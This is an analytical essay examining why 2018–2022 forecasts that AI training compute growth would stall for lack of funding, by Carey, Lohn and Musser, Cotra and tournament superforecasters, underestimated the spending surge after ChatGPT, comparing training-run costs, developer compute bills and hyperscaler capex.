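# Why forecasts that AI compute growth would stall missed the investment surge after ChatGPT

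## What the forecasts claimed and what was being measured

Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts forecast that a lack of money would soon limit the growth of artificial intelligence. Each generation of leading models needed far more computation than the one before, and the analysts doubted that anyone would keep paying for it. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, investors, customers and the largest technology companies put far more money into AI hardware than most of the forecasters had envisioned. Some of the forecasts were still right in what they strictly asserted. To separate the errors from the sound results, we need to look at what each author measured and how much each claimed.

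### The terms

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. Researchers count them in FLOP (floating-point operations) and often give large totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a full day. Lohn and Musser (2022) estimate in *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, that a standard laptop would take about a year to do the same work.

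Training is the computation that produces a model, and a training run is one such computation from start to finish. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular product has to give answers all day. Both training and inference mostly run on accelerators, which are chips suited to the mathematics of machine learning. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common accelerators. A developer can buy the chips or rent them from a cloud company.

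Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and charges against profit over several years. The biggest spenders in AI are the hyperscalers, companies that own very large fleets of data centres. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, the owner of Google. Some frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are part of a hyperscaler, as Google DeepMind is of Alphabet. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of their compute.

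### The trend that started the argument

The debate began with OpenAI's *AI and compute*, a blog post published on 16 May 2018. It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, roughly a tenfold rise each year, and had grown more than 300,000-fold in total. If compute had only kept pace with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold.

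The curve ran from AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, up to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from 2017. AlexNet's creators trained it on two GPUs in under a week, which OpenAI converted to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860. OpenAI counted the operations directly when a paper fully described its network. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the length of the training run, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. It aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value, which is accurate enough for a curve that spans a factor of more than 100,000. The small sample was a greater weakness, because the curve was based on only 15 systems.

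Better chips explain only part of the rise. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers repeatedly finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014 most results used one to eight GPUs; over the next two years the large ones used 10 to 100, so the trend also reflected growing budgets. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon, partly because companies already ran much larger fleets of chips for inference.

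Many readers took the curve as a reason to expect very capable systems soon. Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, that the same data could also support the opposite expectation. Both interpretations depended heavily on whether anyone could afford the next few doublings.

### Three different sums of money

"Spending on AI" can mean the cost of one training run, a developer's compute bill for a year, or the capital expenditure of the whole industry. The early forecasts were mostly about the cost of a training run, but many of the figures people now quote against them measure capital expenditure.

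The cost of a single training run is hard to establish, even for a well-known system. The head of DeepMind said that the hardware behind AlphaGo Zero had cost as much as $35 million, though other projects used it too. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), also written for AI Impacts, estimated that the final run cost about $3 million and the whole project, including preparatory experiments, about $10 million. It assumed that Google's own cost was a tenth of the price it charged the public for its chips. At the public price, the final run alone would have cost $35 million. A forecast's starting figure can therefore differ tenfold depending on whether it uses the list price or the owner's cost. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the usual estimate is $4.6 million.

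A leading training run in 2025 probably cost between about $370 million and $2.4 billion. This range is a projection from GPT-3's $4.6 million, assuming five years of growth at one of two published rates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that amortised cost, including energy, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Amortised cost is the share of a machine's purchase price that falls on the time a job occupies it. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard maintained by the research institute Epoch AI, gives 3.5-fold a year for training costs. The $4.6 million starting figure is a cloud price, which is likely to overstate what an owner would pay. The number of operations is more certain. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

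**A developer's yearly compute bill** covers every training run in the year, the experiments that led up to them, and inference for customers. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's bill is larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports of $16 billion for 2025 and testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026.

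Hyperscalers' capital expenditure reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A February 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put hyperscaler capex at four times its level when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. If the two counts cover the same companies, the earlier level was about $35 billion a quarter. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that hyperscalers' AI capex was expected to total nearly $700 billion in 2026, with some of it going to leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems. In 2018, OpenAI had used the world's entire hardware budget, $1 trillion a year, to show how far off the absolute limits were. By May 2026, Epoch AI expected AI capex alone to approach that rate within the year.

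These sums overlap, but they can't be added together, and one can't be inferred from another. A developer that rents compute pays each year for machines that another company has bought outright. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion to build, but its compute bill for the year was $16 billion. Epoch AI also tentatively estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half.

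Capex of $700 billion in 2026 undermines the wider belief that AI would attract little money, which many people drew from forecasts about single training runs. But it would not refute an analyst who wrote in 2018 that nobody would pay $20 billion for one run.

### Three different kinds of claim

An *upper bound* is the longest time that a trend can last. To calculate it, a forecaster takes a growth rate, a starting cost and the most that anyone could conceivably pay, and works out when the cost would reach that limit. In July 2018, Carey calculated 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who was paying and how fast computation got cheaper. He wrote that "these figures are upper bounds" and that the trend might halt sooner. Only growth at the same rate past the deadline could have proved him wrong, so decades of slower growth would be consistent with his result.

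Epoch AI made an argument of this form as recently as May 2026. It reasoned that the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute for a few years by taking a bigger share of the world's supply. After that, the same pace would require the industry to more than double its capex every year, which Epoch AI thought feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A *slowdown reading* is a claim that existing data show a slowdown in growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. He concluded that growth had stalled. This was a fair description of those three years but a weak basis for predicting the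 next three, because it depended on a handful of very large projects, and the first, AlphaGo Zero, had used an unusually large amount of compute for its date.

Lohn and Musser predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. They also thought the slowdown "may have already begun", since GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days and the trend line predicted 20,000. That is a modest shortfall of about two and a half doublings, or eight months' growth at the 2018 rate, and elsewhere in the same report they describe the 3.4-month doubling as "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. They also expected the compute used in future models to keep growing, which people tend to leave out when they cite the report as a prediction that scaling would stop. CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* went beyond a reduced rate of growth in compute and suggested that demand for the largest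 models was slowing, which is a claim about buyers and needs different evidence.

A *numerical forecast* gives a quantity and a date, so it can turn out too high or too low. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast was that AI compute would grow only about tenfold between 2026 and 2031, or double every 18 months. Other forecasters estimated how many dollars a developer would pay for compute in a given year, which is called willingness to spend. Numerical forecasts are the most useful for learning what people expected. An upper bound is less useful. Carey's limit of $200 billion for a single run, set for a government project on the scale of the atomic bomb programme, doesn't show whether Carey expected $50 million or $50 billion by 2026.

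### The trend ended, and growth did not

The 3.4-month doubling did end. Sevilla and colleagues gathered 123 systems, eight times OpenAI's sample, and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 to 2022, and about ten months for the very largest models. The ten-month estimate came from only 16 models, with a confidence interval from under 8 months to 17. Over nearly the same years as OpenAI's 2018 post, the larger dataset gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's figure was about right for that period. Sevilla and colleagues prefer the explanation that a few companies began funding much bigger projects from late 2015, so a single line through all the points mixed a one-off jump in budgets with the underlying growth.

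Epoch AI now estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over five years, that rate multiplies compute about 3,000 times, compared with about 200,000 times at the 2018 rate of doubling every 3.4 months. Carey and CSET were right that the 2018 rate could not continue, but the later rate is still far from a stall.

The forecasts were therefore wrong about money, and about what a limit on spending implied. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* shows how natural it was to infer a date for the slowdown from such a limit. It cited Carey and CSET for the point that growth far above Moore's law cannot last many years, then asked when scaling would fall back to Moore's law, at around 20 months per doubling. But a limit can date the slowdown only if it stays where the analyst set it, and the forecasts relied on three assumptions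 to keep it fixed.

The first assumption was that the money would come from research budgets. Carey measured private firms by what Amazon and Google spent on research and development, and Lohn and Musser used the price of large scientific projects as their yardstick. The second was that no large consumer revenue would arrive to pay for bigger models. Lohn and Musser noticed OpenAI building products on GPT-3 but saw this as a possible reason why GPT-4 was late, not as a way to pay for it. The third was that the hyperscalers would not start building AI data centres on a large scale as a bet on the future of their whole business. The estimates of chip supply took the existing flow of processors into data centres roughly as given, although the companies that owned those data centres could order many more.

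## How a spending ceiling was turned into a stall date

How long a trend in training costs can last, at most, follows from one formula:

years left = (years per tenfold rise in cost) × log10(ceiling ÷ current cost)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold increases between the current cost and the ceiling. Going from $10 million to $10 billion takes three, so the cost would reach the ceiling in three years if it rose tenfold every year, or in six if it rose tenfold every two years.

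The forecast number of years until the stall depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so setting the ceiling ten times too low brings the stall date forward only by the time spending takes to grow tenfold. The number of years is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so a forecaster who assumes growth twice as fast as it turns out to be gets half the right number of years. The calculation therefore looks very robust to changes in the ceiling but much less robust to changes in the growth rate.

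### Carey's version, 2018

Carey took the growth rate from OpenAI's 2018 post. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months rises tenfold in 0.97 years. The cost rises a little more slowly because chips get cheaper. The price of computation had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but only every twelve years according to more recent figures. Allowing for this, he estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His starting cost was $10 million, which covered AlphaGo Zero and the experiments before its final run.

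He capped the cost of the largest private experiment at $20 billion, because Amazon and Google, the biggest private spenders, had research and development budgets of $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion. He set the US government's ceiling at 1 per cent of GDP, or $200 billion, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

Spending must rise tenfold 3.3 times to go from $10 million to $20 billion, so Carey estimated that private firms could sustain the growth for about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government could sustain it for 5 to 6 years, because its ceiling allowed 4.3 tenfold increases. Carey also considered specialised chips that would make computation a thousand times cheaper than the usual price trend would. These would add three or four years, which brought his outer limit to ten years. For the growth to continue much longer, the economy would have to grow about tenfold a year, and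 he thought only some extremely powerful AI could bring that about.

One of Carey's footnotes contains an error. To find how fast the cost grows, he had to subtract the yearly fall in prices from the yearly growth in compute. A tenfold rise every 0.969 years is 1.032 tenfold steps a year (1 ÷ 0.969), but Carey used 0.969 as the number of steps per year. With the right figure, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, which gives private firms 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government 4.5 to 5.5. His conclusion barely changes because 0.969 happens to be close to its own reciprocal. If compute had been doubling every six months, the same error would have given a tenfold rise in cost every 0.6 years instead of every 1.9.

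The 1 per cent figure is also too high for the programmes it came from. Carey's source had divided the three-year cost of the Manhattan Project by a single year's GDP, and his figure for Apollo covered NASA's entire budget. In *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, Stine (2009) put each programme at 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year. At that share, the government's ceiling would fall to about $80 billion, and projected spending would reach it five or six months earlier.

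Carey was arguing against Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who had recently told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware. Carey called this a bold prediction. By his figures, private organisations would have dropped out before the five years were up, and the government could have kept pace for at most one year more.

### Lohn and Musser's version, 2022

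Lohn and Musser made much the same argument three and a half years later, using cloud prices and different yardsticks. They calculated that one petaflop/s-day cost about $450 on a TPU v3, an AI chip that Google rents out, running at its advertised top speed. In practice, researchers usually expect 30 to 50 per cent of that speed at best, so the true cost would be two to three times as high. They chose the low figure on purpose, to avoid overstating how soon costs would limit growth.

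The forecast's starting cost was for a hypothetical model on the 3.4-month doubling trend line, not an actual one. By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, an amount of compute the forecast priced at more than $450 million. At the same price per unit of compute, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million.

From $450 million, the trend line soon overtakes some very expensive projects:

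| Yardstick | Cost | Date the trend line passes it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US laser-fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Total US GDP | all of it | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as the world had spent on finding the Higgs boson, so they predicted that the trend would break within two to three years.

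Lohn and Musser misstated Apollo's cost as 2.2 per cent of GDP a year. In Stine's report, which they cited, 2.2 per cent is the programme's share of federal spending. Using 0.4 per cent of GDP instead lowers the ceiling by a factor of more than five, to a little over $80 billion. The trend line grows so fast that it reaches this lower ceiling only about eight months earlier, in early 2024.

The authors tested their result against falling chip prices. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the trend line would cross US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, the crossing would come in May 2027. Even if it doubled every year, the crossing would come before 2030.

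They also ran the calculation with a limit on the number of chips instead of spending. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million accelerators each year, probably an overcount, and that each lasted three years. If the trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would take all of those accelerators three years. If supply were ten times their estimate, the date would move to December 2026.

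Everything they varied moved the stall date by a year or less, except the yearly doubling, which they mentioned only in an endnote. They did not vary the 3.4-month doubling time of compute itself.

Lohn and Musser also disagreed with Carey about where the trend stood, without remarking on it. Projected forward from July 2018, Carey's figures put the cost of an experiment at $5 billion to $20 billion by the end of 2021, ten to forty times Lohn and Musser's $450 million. Carey started from AlphaGo Zero, which was well above typical models of its time, and counted the cost of the whole project. Lohn and Musser used a fitted trend line and the cost of a single training run. On such a steep trend, the difference amounts to only a year or so of growth, which may be why it attracted so little attention.

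### The growth rate matters most

The cost of training has grown much more slowly than either calculation assumed. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates costs for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Each estimate could be several times too high or too low, but together they show costs rising about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years. For the largest models alone, Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) gives a slightly slower rate of about 2.8-fold a year. Amortised cost has grown more slowly still, at 2.4-fold a year.

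The table applies these rates to Carey's starting cost and ceilings.

| Growth in cost | Years per tenfold rise | Years from $10 million to $20 billion | Years from $10 million to $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 trend, Carey corrected, slow fall in chip prices | 1.05 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2018 trend, Carey corrected, fast fall in chip prices | 1.28 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 steps a year, Epoch AI | 2.0 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
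| 0.45 steps a year, Cottier and Rahman | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| 2.4-fold a year | 2.6 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

Counting from July 2018, the date when costs reach the private spending ceiling moves from 2022 to early 2025 if costs grow by half an order of magnitude a year, and to early 2027 at the slowest rate. At these slower rates, a tenfold error in the ceiling shifts the date by two years or more, compared with just over one year on the 2018 trend. An error in the starting cost matters just as much, because the calculation uses only the ratio between the two. Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost ranged from $3 million to $35 million, a difference that shifts the date by about two years at the slower rates.

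Lennart Heim, a co-author of the paper by Sevilla and colleagues, made a similar argument in 2023, warning that the hardware for training a single model could in theory cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s (Fortune, 2024). Lohn and Musser had put that point in 2026. Both use US GDP as the ceiling, so most of the extra decade must come from assuming slower growth. Heim also didn't treat 1 per cent of GDP as a fixed spending limit. He said only that a model would have to be very capable to justify spending that much.

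By the time Lohn and Musser published, there was already good evidence that the fast trend had ended. In *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the 2021 post behind the stall interpretation described earlier, Lyzhov estimated that returning to the trend line would take a model with about a hundred times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million to $12 million.

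Carey's private ceiling was more than a thousand times higher than that, so it can't have stopped the trend. It could also no longer be used to date a stall, because the formula gives the time to reach the ceiling *at a constant rate of growth*. Once growth slows, reaching the ceiling takes longer, and most of the money below it is still available to spend.

Lohn and Musser started from the trend line, which included 27 months of growth that had not happened. If they had started from GPT-3, the most expensive model they could price, and still assumed a doubling every 3.4 months from the end of 2021, the cost at their own prices would have reached that of the Higgs search in the second half of 2025, over two years later than they calculated.

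### Has anyone reached the ceiling?

No known training run has come near $20 billion. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database at each date. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so a closed model with no outside estimate may well have cost more. But even $2.4 billion, the top of the range projected earlier for a leading run in 2025, is about an eighth of Carey's private ceiling. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs stayed on trend.

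The comparison is a little unfair to Carey's critics, because his $10 million included preparatory experiments, which now take most of the money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. They also found that final runs made up only 23 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. An "experiment" in Carey's sense therefore costs more than a final run but less than a developer's research compute for a whole year. Even OpenAI's research compute for all of 2024 cost only a quarter of Carey's ceiling.

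The yearly bills have since grown much larger. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic's nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is almost $40 billion annualised, although that covers serving customers as well as research. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, according to confidential documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal and described in Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*. Final runs would cost about $12 billion in total if they again took a tenth of that, or $27 billion at MiniMax's share. A run above $20 billion before 2030 is therefore conceivable, but it depends on a company carrying out a very ambitious plan, and it would come at least six years later than the 2018 trend implied.

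Carey's bound has therefore held, and he was right to disagree with Brockman, since compute did not keep growing tenfold a year until 2023. But the bound has held by such a wide margin that it is weak evidence that he understood what limits spending.

### Research budgets and megaprojects as limits

The research and development figure in a company's accounts is what the company chose to spend on certain kinds of work that year. It leaves out most of the purchase price of data centres, which counts as capital expenditure, and it does not measure what the company could raise by borrowing, selling shares or taking money from other parts of the business. It also does not cover companies that have yet to be founded. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and its annualised compute bill is now about twice what Carey thought the richest technology companies could put into an experiment.

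Carey wanted a figure that was too high, and for research spending it was, because a company that spent its entire research budget on a single experiment would have to stop all its other research. He also allowed for much larger spending if AI produced massive economic gains, but he treated that as an extreme case in which the whole economy grew tenfold a year. He did not consider the more ordinary possibility that a model would sell well enough to pay for a bigger one.

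The megaprojects have a different weakness as a yardstick. Stine compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research into energy technology, partly by who would use the results. The government was the customer for the bomb and the moon landings, while new energy technology had to sell to private buyers to succeed. By this test, a commercial language model is more like energy technology than Apollo, because the money available for the next model depends on what customers will pay, or on what investors think customers will pay.

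The cost of a megaproject can also be too high a ceiling. A company with no prospect of customers would stop long before it had spent $13 billion, and most work on very large models was in that position in January 2022. With enough paying customers, a company could spend well over that amount. The cost of finding the Higgs boson is a poor guide in both cases because nobody expected to earn that money back.

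The historical projects also did not keep to a limit that an observer could have known beforehand. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, but the project cost $2.2 billion. An analyst in 1942 who took the original budget as a ceiling would have been too low by a factor of about fifteen. Willingness to pay rose with the perceived threat and the perceived chance of success. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about the work.

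Lohn and Musser clearly had governments in mind. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would cost over $2 billion, and described this as well within the means of a nation-state. By 2025, private developers may have been paying about that much for a single training run. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model capped spending on a training run at 1 per cent of GDP, a limit also based on national projects.

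### From a broken trend to a turn away from compute

From his ceiling, Carey concluded only that the trend had to end within a decade, and that even a few more years of it would produce extraordinarily large experiments. He calculated that if the trend continued for 3.5 years, to the start of 2022, the largest experiment would pass 7 million petaflop/s-days, a median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Growth continued, but at a lower rate. Grok 4, in 2025, took about 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. The slowdown delayed training runs of this size by about three and a half years.

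Lohn and Musser also argued that, because the trend could not last, progress would have to come mainly from better algorithms and from applications built for particular purposes. They saw signs of this change in Codex, OpenAI's code-writing product, and in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which took only a few weeks to train on 16 of Google's chips. They recommended that US policy put talent ahead of outspending rivals on computing power.

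The argument fails at this inference. Compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but it could have grown at many slower rates, several of them still very fast. The Higgs search, Lohn and Musser's own yardstick, cost about 2,900 times as much as GPT-3, using the usual figure of $4.6 million for GPT-3. Even if chips had not improved, a developer could have multiplied GPT-3's compute by about 2,900 before reaching a cost that Lohn and Musser thought improbable. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, so all the growth up to 2025 fits under their ceiling.

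Lohn and Musser also reported that by 2018 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with a twenty-fifth of the computation it had needed in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For algorithms to improve faster than compute grew, the doubling time for compute would have had to lengthen from 3.4 months to more than 15. This threshold is only approximate, because the AlexNet figure comes from image recognition alone and, as Lohn and Musser noted, some fields had briefly improved much faster. But compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than the threshold rate. They had also written that algorithms were not improving fast enough to make up for lost growth in compute, so a developer who could still afford more compute had good reason to buy it.

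Besides cost, they pointed to the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips, which they considered arguably the main obstacle to larger models. Some experts doubted that developers could split the work much further than they had for GPT-3. If those doubts had proved correct, compute might have levelled off whatever the budget. The worry was reasonable in January 2022, but it was about engineering, and the spending ceiling was not evidence for it. Developers evidently found ways round the problem, since they later trained models with more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

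Some of their advice does not depend on a stall. They warned that a public computing resource for American researchers was unlikely to match what the major laboratories already used, and that a few rich organisations might control the largest models. Both concerns came from the high cost of the leading models, and they become more pressing if companies keep spending.

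## Numerical forecasts of training costs and how they fared

Carey set an upper limit on spending, while other forecasters predicted a specific cost for a specific year. Three of them put the cost of the most expensive training run of 2024 or 2025 at $1 billion, $35 million and $380 million. The $35 million forecast was the least accurate, although it came from people selected for the accuracy of their past forecasts.

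The $1 billion forecast came from a model that Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published in 2020. The model estimated when developers would be able to afford transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its main inputs was willingness to spend, which Cotra measured by the compute cost of the most expensive training run. The $35 million forecast was the median answer of the superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Ben Cottier made the $380 million forecast, writing for Epoch AI in January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT.

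### Two ways to reach a sum

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compared Cotra's forecasts with the tournament's and collected the reasons behind them. Tournament forecasters who gave low estimates mostly multiplied the current cost of a training run by a modest number. Those who gave high estimates used company budgets or past megaprojects to estimate what somebody could afford, and assumed spending would climb quickly to that level.

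Cotra's long-range forecast used the second method. She began with the cash that the relevant companies held, about $50 billion to $100 billion each. Their market values were close to $1 trillion each, and she thought they could probably borrow up to half of that. If AI kept improving, these companies would also make up a growing share of the economy. She concluded that by 2040 one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final training run, so she settled on $100 billion for that run.

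To get from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040, spending must double 6.6 times, or once every 2.3 years. Cotra gave a doubling time of two years for this period, while Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the value in the model. Growth would then slow until spending reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, after which spending would rise with GDP at about 3 per cent a year.

Carey had set a limit of $20 billion based on the research budget of the same kind of company. Cotra counted market value and borrowing, which gave a much higher limit, and her projected spending passes Carey's in the mid-2030s. But her argument starts from a company that has already paid for a $1 billion run and expects the next model to be transformative. Revenue enters her argument only through the companies' growing share of the economy. She did not describe a series of ordinary products, each earning enough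 to justify a somewhat larger model.

Her 2025 figure of $1 billion for a single run had a different basis. It was consistent with OpenAI's 2018 trend and with the resources of a company like Google. She also thought that several companies were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that brought in little revenue. She suspected that the largest runs were secret, and guessed that some unreleased model had already cost $2 million to $8 million to train, using two to eight times the compute of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II. She thought it quite likely that a run would cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

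No public model came close to the second of these figures. In August 2022, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely to me now" because technology shares had fallen.

### Why the superforecasters went so low

The tournament's participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risks. One question asked how much would be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Just over 30 superforecasters answered it. Hadshar worked out from their medians for 2024 and 2050 that they expected spending to double every 8.4 years. Starting from $35 million, this gives about $300 million in 2050.

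The participants also gave low and high estimates (the 5th and 95th percentiles). For 2024, the superforecasters' median low estimate was $10 million and their median high estimate was $70 million. The high estimate doubles every 6.7 years, reaching about $1 billion in 2050. The typical superforecaster therefore saw a one-in-twenty chance that any run in 2050 would cost more than Cotra had expected for 2025.

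In the teams' written reasons, those who favoured low figures argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that growth might already be slowing, and that major companies were cutting costs. They expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth in model size. Some thought that a shortage of text would keep language models smaller. Others suspected that recent spending had been about status, or that developers would build systems from separate modules and keep each experiment small. Most people also agreed that an experiment should not run for more than a few months.

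The claim that training costs were stable was roughly true of the most expensive runs but misleading about cheaper ones. Cottier estimated for Epoch AI that AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in 2017, and that no run cost more until two large language models, Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, about four years later. Over the same years, many more systems appeared that cost between $100,000 and $4 million. Anyone who looked only at the most expensive run saw a plateau, as Lyzhov did in 2021.

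Several teams also argued that the current rate of growth could not continue for many more years. One cited an AI Impacts post, probably Carey's, though Garfinkel's appeared there too. If it was Carey's, the team used an upper bound of 3.5 to 10 years as a reason to expect very little growth over the next two years, which the calculation can't support.

The argument from efficiency is mistaken because the cost of reaching a given level of ability has fallen sharply, but the cost of training the best model has not. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the final run of its V3 model at about $5.6 million in December 2024, and many people considered the model comparable to GPT-4. But the leading American developers used the same kinds of improvement to train better models at greater expense. The limit of a few months restricts the length of a run but not the number of chips in it, and OpenAI had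 already shown in 2018 that most of the growth in compute came from using more chips at once.

Teams that argued for higher spending gave fewer reasons, but their reasons have held up better. They expected spending on development to rise as AI created more value, and they pointed to strong competition between rich companies. They also mentioned a possible national or international megaproject, but the rise in spending has not depended on one.

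Experts began with much higher estimates than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. The experts had been closer to the truth, so the discussion made their forecasts less accurate. Even so, Hadshar found that the experts' forecasts generally ended up about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' did. Between 14 and 21 experts answered the questions she used, and only five or six of them were AI specialists.

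The timing was also unlucky, because participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and more than four months before GPT-4. That excuses some of the error in the 2024 forecast, but much less of the 2050 forecast, because a similar product had 28 years to appear.

### What the most expensive runs have cost

Cottier estimated the cost of a run with this formula:

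hardware cost = training compute ÷ (chip speed per dollar × utilisation × working life)

Chip speed per dollar is the peak number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of hardware can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice, which Cottier took to be 35 per cent. He assumed that a developer replaces its chips after two years. If they lasted four, the estimated cost of the same run would halve. The formula leaves out networking equipment and electricity. Cottier estimated that electricity for GPT-3 cost about $167,000, which would add roughly a fifth to the hardware cost.

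For GPT-3, the formula gives $700,000 if chip prices follow the general GPU trend and $1.1 million at the price of the chips OpenAI actually used. The usual estimate at cloud prices is $4.6 million, and Lyzhov's went as high as $12 million. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 17, mostly because they count costs to different parties. A tenfold forecast error is too large to be noise, unlike an error of two or three times.

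Estimates for later runs identify the model less precisely but are more consistent about the scale. In *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, will_aldred and Lawrence asked Metaculus users to forecast the cost of the most expensive run in each of several years. The question for 2023 resolved at $178 million. Earlier in 2023, Hadshar wrote that Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run to date was more than an order of magnitude below Cotra's $1 billion, so under $100 million. The two figures need not conflict, because a larger model may have appeared later in the year or the estimates may use different prices.

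The best guide to training costs in 2024 is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was released in February 2025 and must have done most of its training the year before. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run cost about $400 million. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's 2024 spending on the final runs of all the models it released was about $500 million, which is consistent with that figure. As of July 2026, the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database still cost only hundreds of millions of dollars.

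Cottier's own forecast depended heavily on its starting estimate. The most expensive run he knew of was Google's Minerva, a language model for mathematics, at $3.27 million in June 2022. If costs had kept rising at the average rate for all 124 systems in his data, about 3.1-fold a year, the leading run would have cost about $60 million at the start of 2025. He thought this was too low. One reason to distrust it is that the data-centre GPUs developers used gave about 2.5 times less computation per dollar than the general GPU trend implied, so cost estimates based on that trend were too low.

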